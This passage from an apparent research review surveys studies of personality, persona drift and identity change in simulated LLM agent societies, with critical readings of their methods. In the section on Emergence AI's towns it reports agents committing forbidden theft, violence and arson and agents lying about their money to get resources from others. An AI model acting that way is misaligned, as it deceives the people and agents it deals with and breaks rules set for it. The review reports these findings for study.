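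In a more informative comparison, the study found that groups mixing different language models were significantly more diverse than groups of agents on the same model. When the researchers emptied the prompt, the agents in a mixed group became about as similar as agents that shared a model. The diversity seems to have come from combining different models with a prompt that set up a social situation. This is evidence against the idea that conversation by itself produces much individuality among copies of one model.

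### Agents that act on needs

In a project led by Masatoshi Fujiyama at Japan's University of Electro-Communications, agents had to survive in a simulated environment, with no assigned tasks. Fujiyama, Orihara and colleagues (2025) presented it at a Japanese AI conference as *Continuous Emergence of Individuality in LLM Agents through Interaction with the Environment* (translated title). They argue that assigning characters and roles in advance limits the social behaviour a simulation can show. Most of their agents formed clusters and a few stayed isolated. The researchers report that survival rates, the direction of what the agents said and personality changes varied with whether an agent was in a cluster, but their abstract gives no figures.

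Even with figures, this comparison could not show that contact with other agents changed their personalities, because the agents were not assigned to clusters at random. An agent in a favourable spot might both live longer and meet more neighbours, and an agent that lives longer has more time to change.

The project became widely known through press reports, which confused it with the Tokyo experiment. Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows* describes Fujiyama's work but cites Takata and colleagues' paper as its source. According to the article, the researchers used Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which ranks human needs from food and safety, through company and esteem, to fulfilling one's potential. Fujiyama told Live Science that basing decisions on needs instead of pre-programmed roles encourages human-like behaviour and personalities.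 The conference abstract does not mention Maslow, so this report relies on the article for that part of the design.

A list of needs is less specific than a persona, but the designer still sets it in advance. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) describes a different system that shows how much a designer can build into agents through needs. Its agents follow a workflow based on Maslow's hierarchy, in which basic needs come before higher ones. A language model evaluates how each event affects an agent's needs, and the software turns the resulting motive into a sequence of actions.

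Suppose two identical agents follow the rule "meet the lowest unmet need first", but one starts beside a food store and the other far from it. The first is soon fed and goes looking for company, while the second spends its days foraging alone. An observer might call one sociable and the other self-reliant. Since both follow the same rule, this difference comes from their circumstances, though the rule determines what kind of difference can appear. If the agents swapped places and their characters swapped too, "state" would be a better word than "trait". The difference would arise even if the agents never talked to each other.

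The names of the needs also carry associations from the training data. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist whom Live Science asked about the study, thought the approach made sense because models learn from stories about people, and those stories are full of needs. That helps explain why needs-driven agents seem lifelike. It also makes it harder to call their behaviour spontaneous, because a model told "you need to belong" was trained on many stories in which characters act on that need. A fairer test would compare Maslow's list with one in a scrambled order, or with invented needs that no story describes.

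### Agents that rewrite their own identity

In the experiments above, researchers infer personality from agents' answers or behaviour. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents edit a written description of themselves. Each of its 25 agents starts with its own character, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless. The study therefore cannot show whether identical agents become different, but it does show what agents add to their identities when allowed to.

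The agents live in a desert where each loses water at every tick, the simulation's unit of time, and dies when it has none left. They have eight possible actions, including moving, trading, talking and attacking. Each agent has two profiles of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original profile never changes, while the current one starts as a copy that the agent may revise during reflection. As in Smallville, reflection starts when an importance threshold is reached. The model then receives both profiles and a selection of important memories, and either revises the current profile or leaves it unchanged.

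All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the main pilot, Ng and colleagues varied how much water each agent lost per tick: one, two or three units. They ran each condition three times with all 25 agents, for up to 300 ticks. The central water source yields about 37 units per tick, enough for 25 agents at the lowest rate of loss but not at the higher ones.

Over the nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, with 27, concerned honesty with oneself. Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a ruthless cult leader, resolved not to use spiritual language to hide a desire for power. In the reflection step, each agent has to compare two descriptions of itself and decide whether it has changed, which invites this kind of confession even though the prompt never mentions self-deception. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this,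 and add that the model's training to be helpful and harmless may encourage the same language. They sorted the boundaries into groups after seeing them, without independent raters.

Raw counts of added boundaries can overstate moral improvement. In one run at the lowest rate of water loss, the seven ruthless agents gained nine boundaries between them. Merging close paraphrases and counting only the boundaries that protect other people reduces that gain to one. One of these agents, Mire, began with no boundaries and added five, four of which were not about protecting anyone.

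Death also distorts the results, because an agent has to live long enough to reflect. In the first of the three runs at each rate of water loss, nine agents changed their boundaries at the lowest rate and four at each of the higher rates. No agent at the higher rates survived to the end, so the lower counts don't show that hardship makes identities more stable. The results also depend on the settings. In a separate 40-tick study, the number of agents that revised their identities fell from five to two to one as the researchers raised the importance needed for reflection from 40 to 80 to 150.

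Ng and colleagues use "identity drift" to mean only a change in the document, which need not reflect a lasting value or a change in conduct. They tested a single model and have not yet run the condition without personas that would show how much of the change comes from the model's default tendencies.

The influence of other agents also remains untested. Hale, a profiteering water trader, rewrote his profile most extensively, revising it five times in one run and ending up describing himself as capable of self-deception. He did so without completing any trades, although he may have had other contact with his neighbours. Ng and colleagues hypothesise that changes in moral boundaries spread through social contact, and plan to test this by checking whether similar changes follow the paths of interaction between agents.

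## Do agents keep an assigned personality when they interact?

Ng and colleagues let their agents rewrite their own descriptions, but in most simulations the persona in the system prompt stays the same and the designer relies on the agent to follow it. Agents often stop following it, and they tend to lose part of their original personality over a long conversation. It is less clear how much of this loss other agents cause, because personas also fade in agents that write alone or answer a fixed list of questions.

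### The first experiments

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave each GPT-3.5 agent one of two personality profiles. The prompt for "creative" agents described a character who is extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the prompt for "analytical" agents described the opposite traits. Every agent took a Big Five inventory, wrote a personal story of about 800 words and took the inventory again. In a second version, each agent read a story by an agent with the other profile before writing its own, so the interaction consisted of reading a single text, with no reply.

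The creative agents' scores stayed stable whether they wrote alone or after reading a partner's story. The analytical agents' scores rose on all five traits after writing alone, towards those of the creative agents. They also rose after the agents read a creative agent's story, but by less. If the analytical agents had been taking on their partners' personalities, their scores should have moved further with a partner than without one, so Frisch and Giulianelli describe them as inconsistent rather than as aligning with their partners.

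The agents' language did converge. When they wrote alone, a simple classifier could identify the writer's profile from counts of word categories 98.5 per cent of the time. After they had read each other's stories, its accuracy fell to 66.15 per cent. The creative agents adapted their language more, using more words for sadness and other negative emotions. The 98.5 per cent figure may be somewhat inflated, because some agents named their own traits in their stories despite instructions not to.

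In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes from a psychology experiment and used questionnaires to track changes. They ran 20 conversations for each of nine models. These agents had no assigned persona, so this part of the study tested whether a model's default manner is stable. Larger models drifted more than smaller ones, and size mattered more than which company had made the model. The transcripts suggest a possible reason, which is that larger models invented personal details, such as mothers and childhoods, that then became part of their own prompts, while small models often talked about being an AI.

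Choi and colleagues then gave personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had both drifted strongly. Some personas were sensitive and empathetic, while others were outgoing and focused on goals. The researchers conclude that assigning a persona may not help an agent stay consistent. They also cite Frisch and Giulianelli as showing that agents adopt one another's personas, but that study found this only in the agents' wording, not in their personality inventory scores.

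### Debates, neighbours and a café

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent in favour and one against. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models. They converted each message into a vector representing its meaning and tracked how the vectors changed over the debate.

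Debates between copies of the same model started out alike whichever model was used, but ended in a region typical of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like because an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. The regions reappeared when the researchers repeated some of the debates with new random seeds, and when neither agent had a side to defend. Anthropic reported a similar but extreme case in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90 per cent of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words.

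When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 per cent for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Part of the average may reflect shared subject matter, because a mixed pair's final messages come from the same conversation, while the comparison messages come from two separate ones.

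Some models moved much more than others. Ko and Geiping measured each model's movement relative to where it ends up when it debates its own copy:

pull = movement towards the partner's usual endpoint ÷ distance between the two usual endpoints

A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Models paired with Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does, and models paired with GPT-4o mini flattered more. All of them also moved sideways, by about 0.8 of the same distance, so a mixed debate is not simply an average of two styles. The opinions of GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents tended to drift towards neutrality, while Grok kept an extreme position throughout.

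Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preset Identities*, tracked opinions in a larger group of thirty GPT-4o agents playing residents who discussed a proposed waste incinerator over 21 steps. On a scale from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection), ten residents started at 1, ten at 4 and ten at 7. The researchers ran each of seven conditions ten times.

The residents' final positions differed from their assigned ones by an average of 0.84 points without any conversation and 0.97 points after ordinary conversation, so talking to neighbours added only 0.13 points. The scale makes some movement likely, since a resident at 7 can only move down and one at 1 can only move up. The neutral residents are better evidence because they could move either way. They ended on the environmental side in every condition, which suggests that the model itself leans that way. The shift was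 0.69 points without conversation and still 0.19 points after a newcomer had made emotional appeals for economic growth.

Persuasion changed agents' opinions, though often only partly. Reasoned environmental arguments produced the largest average departure, 1.30 points. In separate interviews after the emotional economic appeals, eight of the ten environmentalists had moved from 7 to 6. They accepted that jobs mattered but rated their trust in the speaker at only 3 out of 7. In a single 75-step simulation of a café with ten agents, two agents that had never spoken before became the pair that interacted most in the final phase, yet they still disagreed about how to carry out their plans, so frequent contact is a poor sign of convergence. The persuasion results also concern opinions, and an agent can change its mind about an incinerator without changing its personality.

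### Why a persona might fade

Researchers have proposed four mechanisms. The simplest is that the persona becomes a smaller part of the prompt. A persona of 200 tokens makes up half of a 400-token prompt but only 1 per cent of a 20,000-token one. A model gives different weights to earlier tokens when it chooses the next one, a process called attention. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that as a conversation went on, Llama 2 70B strayed from its instructions and gave less weight to the system prompt. The researchers hypothesise that this "attention decay" causes the drift.

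Imitation is another possible explanation, because a model tends to continue in the style of the text in front of it. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. Some agents dropped their role and took on their partner's. For example, a customer agent booking a room began offering packages as if it were the hotel. This happened in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and setting, and usually after seven or more turns. Models that reason before answering did it almost as often as other models (32.8 against 37.7 per cent).

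The third explanation is that models learn to agree during training. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement, and the model is trained on those ratings. Two such models in conversation may move towards consensus even if their personas are supposed to argue.

Finally, the agent may return to the model's default character. Companies train their models to act as a helpful assistant, and a persona changes that behavior only temporarily. If the persona weakens, the agent should act like the assistant again, whoever its partner is.

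### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a model is to its default character. The measure, like a persona vector, is a direction in the model's activations. The researchers had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as themselves. To get the assistant axis, they subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The further along this axis a response lies, the more the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant.

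Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour, which is good evidence that the axis measures something real. When prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen. After researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening particular internal features also shifted a model between assistant and role-play.

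Lu and colleagues then followed models without personas through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a response's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Apparently gradual drift may therefore often be a reaction to the current topic.

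A simulated villager that loses its persona would drift the opposite way, towards the assistant. Lu and colleagues did not test this, but *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) comes close. The study had models play human users and measured a similar direction for the user role. The role's strength declined over the conversation with all four kinds of prompt. However, the other speaker was an assistant, so imitation could also explain the decline.

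### Which explanation fits best?

A persona can fade without another agent. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and asked them prepared questions for over 100 rounds. The questions did not adapt to the answers and gave the agents no opposing personality to copy. The agents' Big Five scores still moved away from those of the characters and towards those of the same model without a persona. This favours a return to the default character, rather than copying a partner, as the explanation.

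The scores also moved more when the questions were practical requests, such as for recipes or travel plans, than when they were about the character's life. Both kinds of conversation had the same number of rounds, so length alone would not predict the difference, although answers to practical requests may be longer. The persona also stayed in the prompt throughout, because no conversation exceeded the model's context window. A likelier reason is that a character talking about itself keeps adding in-character text to the prompt, while a recipe adds text that sounds like an assistant.

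Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tested what happens when the persona text disappears. Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to refer to Paul as someone else after a series of automated status checks. The harness was sending the persona only at the start of a session. When Fraile Navarro sent it with every turn, the agent kept the character in all 46 tests. When it was sent only once, the agent lost the character in 37 of 40 sessions, and 15 status checks caused no more failures than one. But after a conversation with a person that included many references to Paul, none of 20 agents lost the character, even without the persona text.

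Some agents in this experiment also seemed to recover after the user corrected them, and chatted normally. But when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 still answered as Paul. The rest answered as Claude, the model's default identity. All 17 agents whose persona had remained in the system prompt answered as Paul. A smooth conversation is therefore weak evidence that an agent still has its persona.

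Evidence from long programming sessions counts against the simplest version of attention decay, in which a model drifts because its instructions make up too little of the prompt. When a session grows too long, the software running the model replaces part of it with a summary, which should reduce drift if this explanation is right. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 of these summaries and found practically no change in the model's drift from its usual manner, whereas a single reminder largely restored that manner. The summaries may have preserved the drifted style. The models were also playing their default assistant, so the result may not apply to other characters.

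Imitation is needed to explain other findings. Models commented more on the conversation when their partner was Claude Haiku and flattered more when it was GPT-4o mini. A return to the default character would not depend on the partner in this way. Frisch and Giulianelli's creative agents are an even clearer case, because they picked up words for negative emotions, which neither training to be agreeable nor a cheerful default character would encourage.

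Shekkizhar and colleagues' results are consistent with agents both imitating each other and returning to their default behavior. Customer agents took on the seller's role more often than seller agents took on the customer's, although imitation alone should affect both equally. A return to the default could explain the difference, because a seller serves a customer, which is close to the work models are trained to do.

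The effect of agreeable training is the hardest to isolate because the default assistant is also agreeable. Pairing agents with a rude partner would help separate the three explanations. If agents imitate their partner, they should become rude. If they are trained to be agreeable, they should give in. If they return to the default, they should stay calm and helpful. On current evidence, imitation best explains changes in wording, and a return to the default best explains changes in inventory scores.

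### Can designers prevent it?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies in 1,200 conversations, using four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each 28-turn conversation, an agent played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend, played by another model, about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

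| Remedy | First rating | Last rating | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without intervention, the student lost most of the behaviour described in its persona in 14 replies. Repeating the full persona helped, but the harness removed the repeated text after one reply, and the ratings soon fell again. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better overall than intervening on a schedule.

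In the most successful condition, another model compared the student's recent ratings with the first ones and wrote instructions to correct the differences. The 87 per cent probably overstates how well this preserves a character, because that model saw the individual items of the scale used to measure success. The method also poses a problem for research on personality change, because repeatedly returning agents to their first scores would suppress the change that researchers want to observe.

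Another option is to change the model. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models on posts and dialogues labelled with MBTI types. The trained models displayed a given personality no better than the original models did with only a prompt. This was a weak test, because the models judging the dialogues often disagreed. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* proposes split-softmax, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced role-switching to 9 per cent by having agents reply in a fixed structure at selected points.

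Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the assistant axis. If a response falls below the minimum, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring it back:

new activations = old activations + (minimum − position) × axis

Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them, without reducing the models' abilities. But it would make the problem worse for a simulated villager by holding the agent close to the assistant. The researchers note that the same formula can set a maximum instead, which could keep a villager away from the assistant but would not determine which of the many other characters the villager became.

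### Emergence AI's towns

The company Emergence AI tested whether agents behave differently when the agents around them run on other models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents had jobs such as scientist or conflict mediator, could propose and vote on laws, and needed energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three.

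All ten agents in the Claude town survived the 15 days and committed no crimes. The Grok town died out within four days, after a wave of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died too. Three agents survived in the mixed town. The table shows what share of each model's actions were crimes.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
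| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, and that Claude agents became slightly less law-abiding. Emergence AI's blog post about the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, goes further and describes Claude agents adopting intimidation and theft.

The evidence is weak. Emergence AI built the platform, ran the simulations and reported the results itself. It ran each set-up "several times" and says that the broad pattern was consistent, but the figures come from one run per town. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes. These three also had different jobs from most agents in the Grok town, which lasted only four days. The Claude figure represents three crimes, all by the same agent, in 8,168 actions. The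 total for the mixed town is also uncertain, since the blog post gives 352 crimes and the paper gives 237.

However, the Claude agents appeared to lie less in the mixed town than in their own, even though the other agents there behaved worse. In the Claude agents' own town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of agents lying about their money, typically by claiming to have none while asking others for some. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have told three or four such lies, but none were confirmed. These numbers are again very small.

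Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think the agents had time to develop distinct personality traits. Akkil and colleagues counted crimes, votes, relationships and public posts, but did not measure personality. A fairer test of the towns' influence would give each model's agents the same jobs in both settings, compare them over the same days, and run each town's simulation enough times to show how much its results vary by chance.

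## What happens when personality change is built into the simulation?

Some designers want a simulated villager to stay in character and treat drift as a fault, but others write personality change into the program. In one design, the language model rewrites an agent's persona after the agent has had some experiences. In another, the personas of successful agents multiply over many generations and those of unsuccessful agents die out. Because the program almost guarantees change, the useful results are about which direction personalities change in and whether the agents' experiences determine that direction.

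### Rewriting the persona every night

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Agents*, built a simulated town of ten agents, meant to give product designers ideas about how users might behave. GPT-4 models run the agents. Each persona has five parts: basic facts such as age and job, a current state, a description of the Big Five traits, inner conflicts, and preferences such as goals and hobbies. Only the basic facts are permanent. A day in the town goes like this:

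1. The model plans the agent's day from its persona and memories, and gives each activity a goal from a fixed list, such as learning, relaxation or exercise.
2. The agent carries out the plan and talks to other agents.
3. For each activity, the model picks one of seven emotions and describes the agent's feelings in the first person. If the emotion swings far enough, the model reconsiders the rest of the plan.
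4. The model selects the events and feelings that matter most to someone with this persona, and the harness stores a summary in long-term memory.
5. At the end of the day, the model writes an "insight" about what happened.
6. The model rewrites the persona in a fixed order: state, traits, conflicts, preferences. The next day's plan starts from the new text.

Benjamin, for example, is an introverted computer science student. After another agent, Zoe, encouraged him to live more healthily, the model added to his persona that there is more to life than work. Pleasant conversations also made his persona more outgoing, which leads the model to plan more conversations. Here the model rewrites an agent's traits, which the harness kept fixed in Smallville.

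To test the design, the researchers ran three agents for seven days with the full program and again without the insight and rewriting steps. They gave the agents the BFI-44 for each day and calculated the average size of the day-to-day change in trait scores. They also measured how much the agents' plans differed between days.

| Agent | Trait change, full program | Trait change, no rewriting | Plan difference, full program | Plan difference, no rewriting |
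|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | 4.37 | 0 | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| Isabella | 6.52 | 0 | 2.29 | 1.42 |
| Sophia | 6.77 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.47 |

The trait changes are presumably totals over several items, because an average on the inventory's five-point scale can change by at most 4.

The zeros are weaker evidence that rewriting causes the change than they seem, because the researchers had altered the test in a way that makes zeros likely. At first, scores varied considerably even when an agent's state was the same. The researchers then had the model fill in the questionnaire for several days side by side and told it to concentrate on the differences between days. Without rewriting, the persona is the same every day, so the model has little reason to give different answers and the earlier variation is hidden. When the persona is rewritten, the model sees several versions of it and an instruction to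 look for differences, which may exaggerate the change.

The plans are better evidence because they don't depend on a questionnaire. The researchers counted how often each goal appeared in each plan and calculated the distance between the two lists of counts. Replacing one study session with one walk gives a distance of about 1.41, and replacing two different activities with two new ones gives 2. Isabella's days therefore differed by roughly one activity when her persona wasn't rewritten and by a little more than two when it was. This suggests that the new persona text affected behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agents' experiences mattered, since any new text might have made the plans more varied. The researchers could have tested this by giving Isabella a rewritten persona based on another agent's day.

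All three agents also became less neurotic. Li and colleagues suspect that the model is biased toward positive content, and warn that over time this could make different agents develop in the same direction.

Thirty people then read text records covering three days and ranked four versions by how human the development looked. The full program, which changes the personality every night, came first with a score of 29.9 on TrueSkill, a system for turning rankings into ratings. The version without rewriting scored 23.2, a version with simpler personas 23.0, and the records of a real person 21.2, though the differences among these three were not statistically significant. Some raters explained that the real person hardly changed.

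### Changing the experience instead of the rule

An earlier study did vary what happened to the agent. In *AFSPP*, He and Zhang (2024) simulated a café with three agents running on GPT-4. In one experiment, they instructed Agnes to quarrel with her boyfriend Anty, treat him gently, break up with him or propose marriage. After a single conversation, Anty wrote a reflection about her and took two personality tests. The researchers ran each condition ten times and also tested Anty without any conversation.

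His average score for Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people, was 31.7 without a conversation and about 21 after each of the four conversations, including both the proposal and the break-up. He also gave more extraverted answers after all four, even the quarrel. These scores seem to have depended more on whether the prompt included a reflection about a relationship than on what happened in the relationship. What happened did affect his answers on thinking and feeling. He chose "thinking" answers an average of 13.9 times after the break-up and 6.5 times after the proposal.

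Three members of the *Evolving Agents* team returned to persona change in 2025 with a more gradual mechanism. *EvoAgents*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes agents with three layers: emotions, longer-lasting states and personality traits. Emotions can change with every action. When a timer runs out, the model proposes a new state, and the software compares its meaning with that of the agent's recent emotions, giving more weight to those that were stronger or lasted longer. If the comparison passes a threshold, the software accepts the new state. When a second timer runs out, the software compares a proposed trait with the agent's earlier states in the same way. A single bad afternoon should therefore affect an agent's mood without changing its personality. This is a sensible way to program the distinction between states and traits, although the stability of a trait depends on the timers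 and thresholds the designer chooses.

The ablation, in which the researchers switched layers off, provides little evidence about personality because it measured the language of conversations. With all three layers, the share of neutral language fell from 0.754 in a Smallville-style program to 0.682, and the share of positive language rose from 0.238 to 0.309. With the personality layer alone, the shares were 0.758 and 0.235, practically the same as in the Smallville-style program. Most of the improvement came from adding emotions to the personality layer. The paper also reports more diverse text, but both of its diversity scores were slightly lower with the full program than with the Smallville-style one. It reports no human ratings.

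Li and colleagues then simulated a classroom with eight students and a teacher. They modelled it on the Pygmalion effect, the theory that pupils do better when their teacher expects more of them. The teacher's instructions subtly favoured some students. Over 30,240 steps the agents held 279 conversations, and the teacher started far more of them with the favoured students. The correlation between the number of conversations and a student's group was 0.91.

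The two groups differed significantly in how their sociability, compassion and responsibility changed, with p-values of 0.029, 0.047 and 0.049. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved.) These results are fragile. The inventory measures five traits and 15 narrower facets, and testing all 20 would produce an average of one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The paper lists seven comparisons, and none of the three results would remain significant after correcting for just those seven. The eight students also shared a teacher and a classroom, so they are not independent observations. The p-value for negative emotionality, the trait that the researchers plot student by student, was 0.13.

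Some designers replace the persona text with numbers, which makes it easier to see how the rule affects the result. In *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) give each agent eight weights, one for each psychological type in Carl Jung's theory, from which the MBTI derives. The weights add up to 1, and the dominant type has the largest. Whenever the agent uses a type to answer a question, the software adds 0.06 to that type's temporary weight. If a weaker type catches up with the dominant one, the model determines whether to reorganise the personality.

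If an agent's dominant weight is 0.40 and its weight for extraverted feeling is 0.04, six questions that call for extraverted feeling raise the second weight to 0.40. The researchers' test asked 15 questions aimed at the same type, so a large shift was almost inevitable. They scored whether each outcome followed a pattern that the theory allows, and called this "personality shift accuracy". It measures how reliably a model follows their rule. GPT-4 and Qwen 3 scored 100 per cent, and Llama 4 scored 92 per cent.

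### Letting successful personas reproduce

In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) studied selection by treating personality descriptions as genes. Each of their 30 agents was described in an English sentence of about ten words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals."

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 4 points. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. If both defect, each earns 1. One generation of the simulation had four steps:

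1. Llama 2 read an agent's sentence and a record of the last two rounds, and chose a move. Two players with two possible moves over two rounds make 16 possible records (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The software asked about each of them and stored the 16 answers as the agent's strategy.
2. Every agent played 20 rounds against every other. Each move had a 5 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.
3. The software drew the parents of the next generation at random, in proportion to their average earnings. An agent that earned 3 points per round was twice as likely to be drawn as one that earned 1.5.
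4. Each copied sentence had a 5 per cent chance of mutation. The software then told the model to rephrase it in a more cooperative or a more selfish tone, choosing the direction at random.

The researchers ran this for 1,000 generations and repeated the process 15 times. The agents never talked. After Llama 2 had turned a sentence into an agent's 16 moves, the rest of the simulation for that agent was arithmetic.

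### Why defection wins once and cooperation can win repeatedly

Suppose first that the agents play only one round, and that a share p of them cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability p and earns 4, and otherwise earns nothing. A defector earns 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. Their expected earnings are:

cooperating: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

defecting: 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

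Defecting always earns exactly one point more than cooperating, however many cooperators there are. If half the agents cooperate, cooperators earn 2 and defectors 3. If agents reproduce in proportion to their earnings, the cooperators' share falls from 50 per cent to 40 in the next generation, then to 29 and then to 18. Everyone earns less as this share, p, falls. The average payoff is 3p + 1, which drops from 4 when all cooperate to 1 when none do.

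Repetition changes this because an agent can respond to what its partner did before. Take a simple strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over 20 rounds, two such agents earn 80 points each. Against an agent that always defects, tit for tat loses the first round and then defects too, so it earns 19 points and its partner 24. Two constant defectors earn 20 each. If a share p of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, the expected earnings are:

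tit for tat: 80p + 19(1 − p) = 61p + 19

always defect: 24p + 20(1 − p) = 4p + 20

Tit for tat now does better than defection as soon as p exceeds 1/57, or just under 2 per cent. Among 30 agents, two playing tit for tat are enough, because they lose only a little to each defector and gain far more from each other.

Cooperation of this kind is still vulnerable. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 4. Agents that always cooperate avoid this and can spread while the agents around them cooperate too, but defectors can easily exploit them. Populations can therefore swing between cooperation and defection, as Suzuki and Arita's did.

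### Which traits spread

In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, selfish sentences took over first, and agents cooperated in only about 5 per cent of moves until around generation 300. Sentences about collective achievement then spread, and cooperation rose to about 55 per cent. It peaked at 75 per cent around generation 850, when a typical sentence was "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." Fifty generations later, sentences about personal success had reduced cooperation to 15 per cent.

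Over all 15 runs, cooperation averaged 31 per cent. In a comparison without language, where mutation changed the 16 stored moves directly, it averaged 50 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how Llama 2 translated sentences into moves. Even the most cooperative of the seven starting sentences produced cooperation only about 70 per cent of the time, and the most selfish about 10 per cent. With language, populations also stayed much the same for long periods and then changed abruptly, because one reworded sentence can change many moves at once.

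The words in the agents' sentences mostly matched their behaviour. Agents whose sentences contained "gently" or "harmony" cooperated often, and those with "trampling" or "disregard" were often in games where both sides defected. But nice agents did not always score well. Partners exploited agents with "good" in their sentence in about 40 per cent of rounds. "Caring" was among the words linked to the highest payoffs, partly because agents with that word successfully defected in a quarter of rounds. Suzuki and Arita attribute this to sentences that combined personal ambition with "genuinely caring for others' feelings".

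These word counts do not show that a word caused the success. An agent's offspring inherit its whole sentence, so a word with no effect can spread because it appears alongside one that matters. Biologists call this hitchhiking when it happens with genes.

### Removing the direction from mutation

In Suzuki and Arita's program, the instruction for mutation already named cooperation and selfishness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents*, removed those terms and asked the model only to rephrase a description within ten words. They also wrongly say that the earlier model lacked natural selection, although its agents reproduced in proportion to their earnings. Their own selection is harsher. After each generation, the 15 highest earners keep their descriptions, and the 15 lowest earners receive copies of those descriptions.

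The game and its payoffs were the same, but each agent played 30 rounds with one random partner, and the model chose each move during play. After each round, an agent's description had a 5 per cent chance of being reworded, so about four in five descriptions changed at least once per generation.

Most runs ended near full cooperation or full defection within 50 generations. In the table, a run counts as cooperative if cooperation settled above 75 per cent, and as defecting if it settled below 25 per cent. The remaining runs met neither condition.

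| Model | Mutation chance | Temperature | Cooperative runs | Defecting runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | 5% | 0.95 | 25 | 22 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Air | 10% | 0.95 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| GLM-4-Air | 5% | 0.75 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5% | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 0.95 | 15 | 0 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5% | 0.75 | 9 | 6 | 16 |

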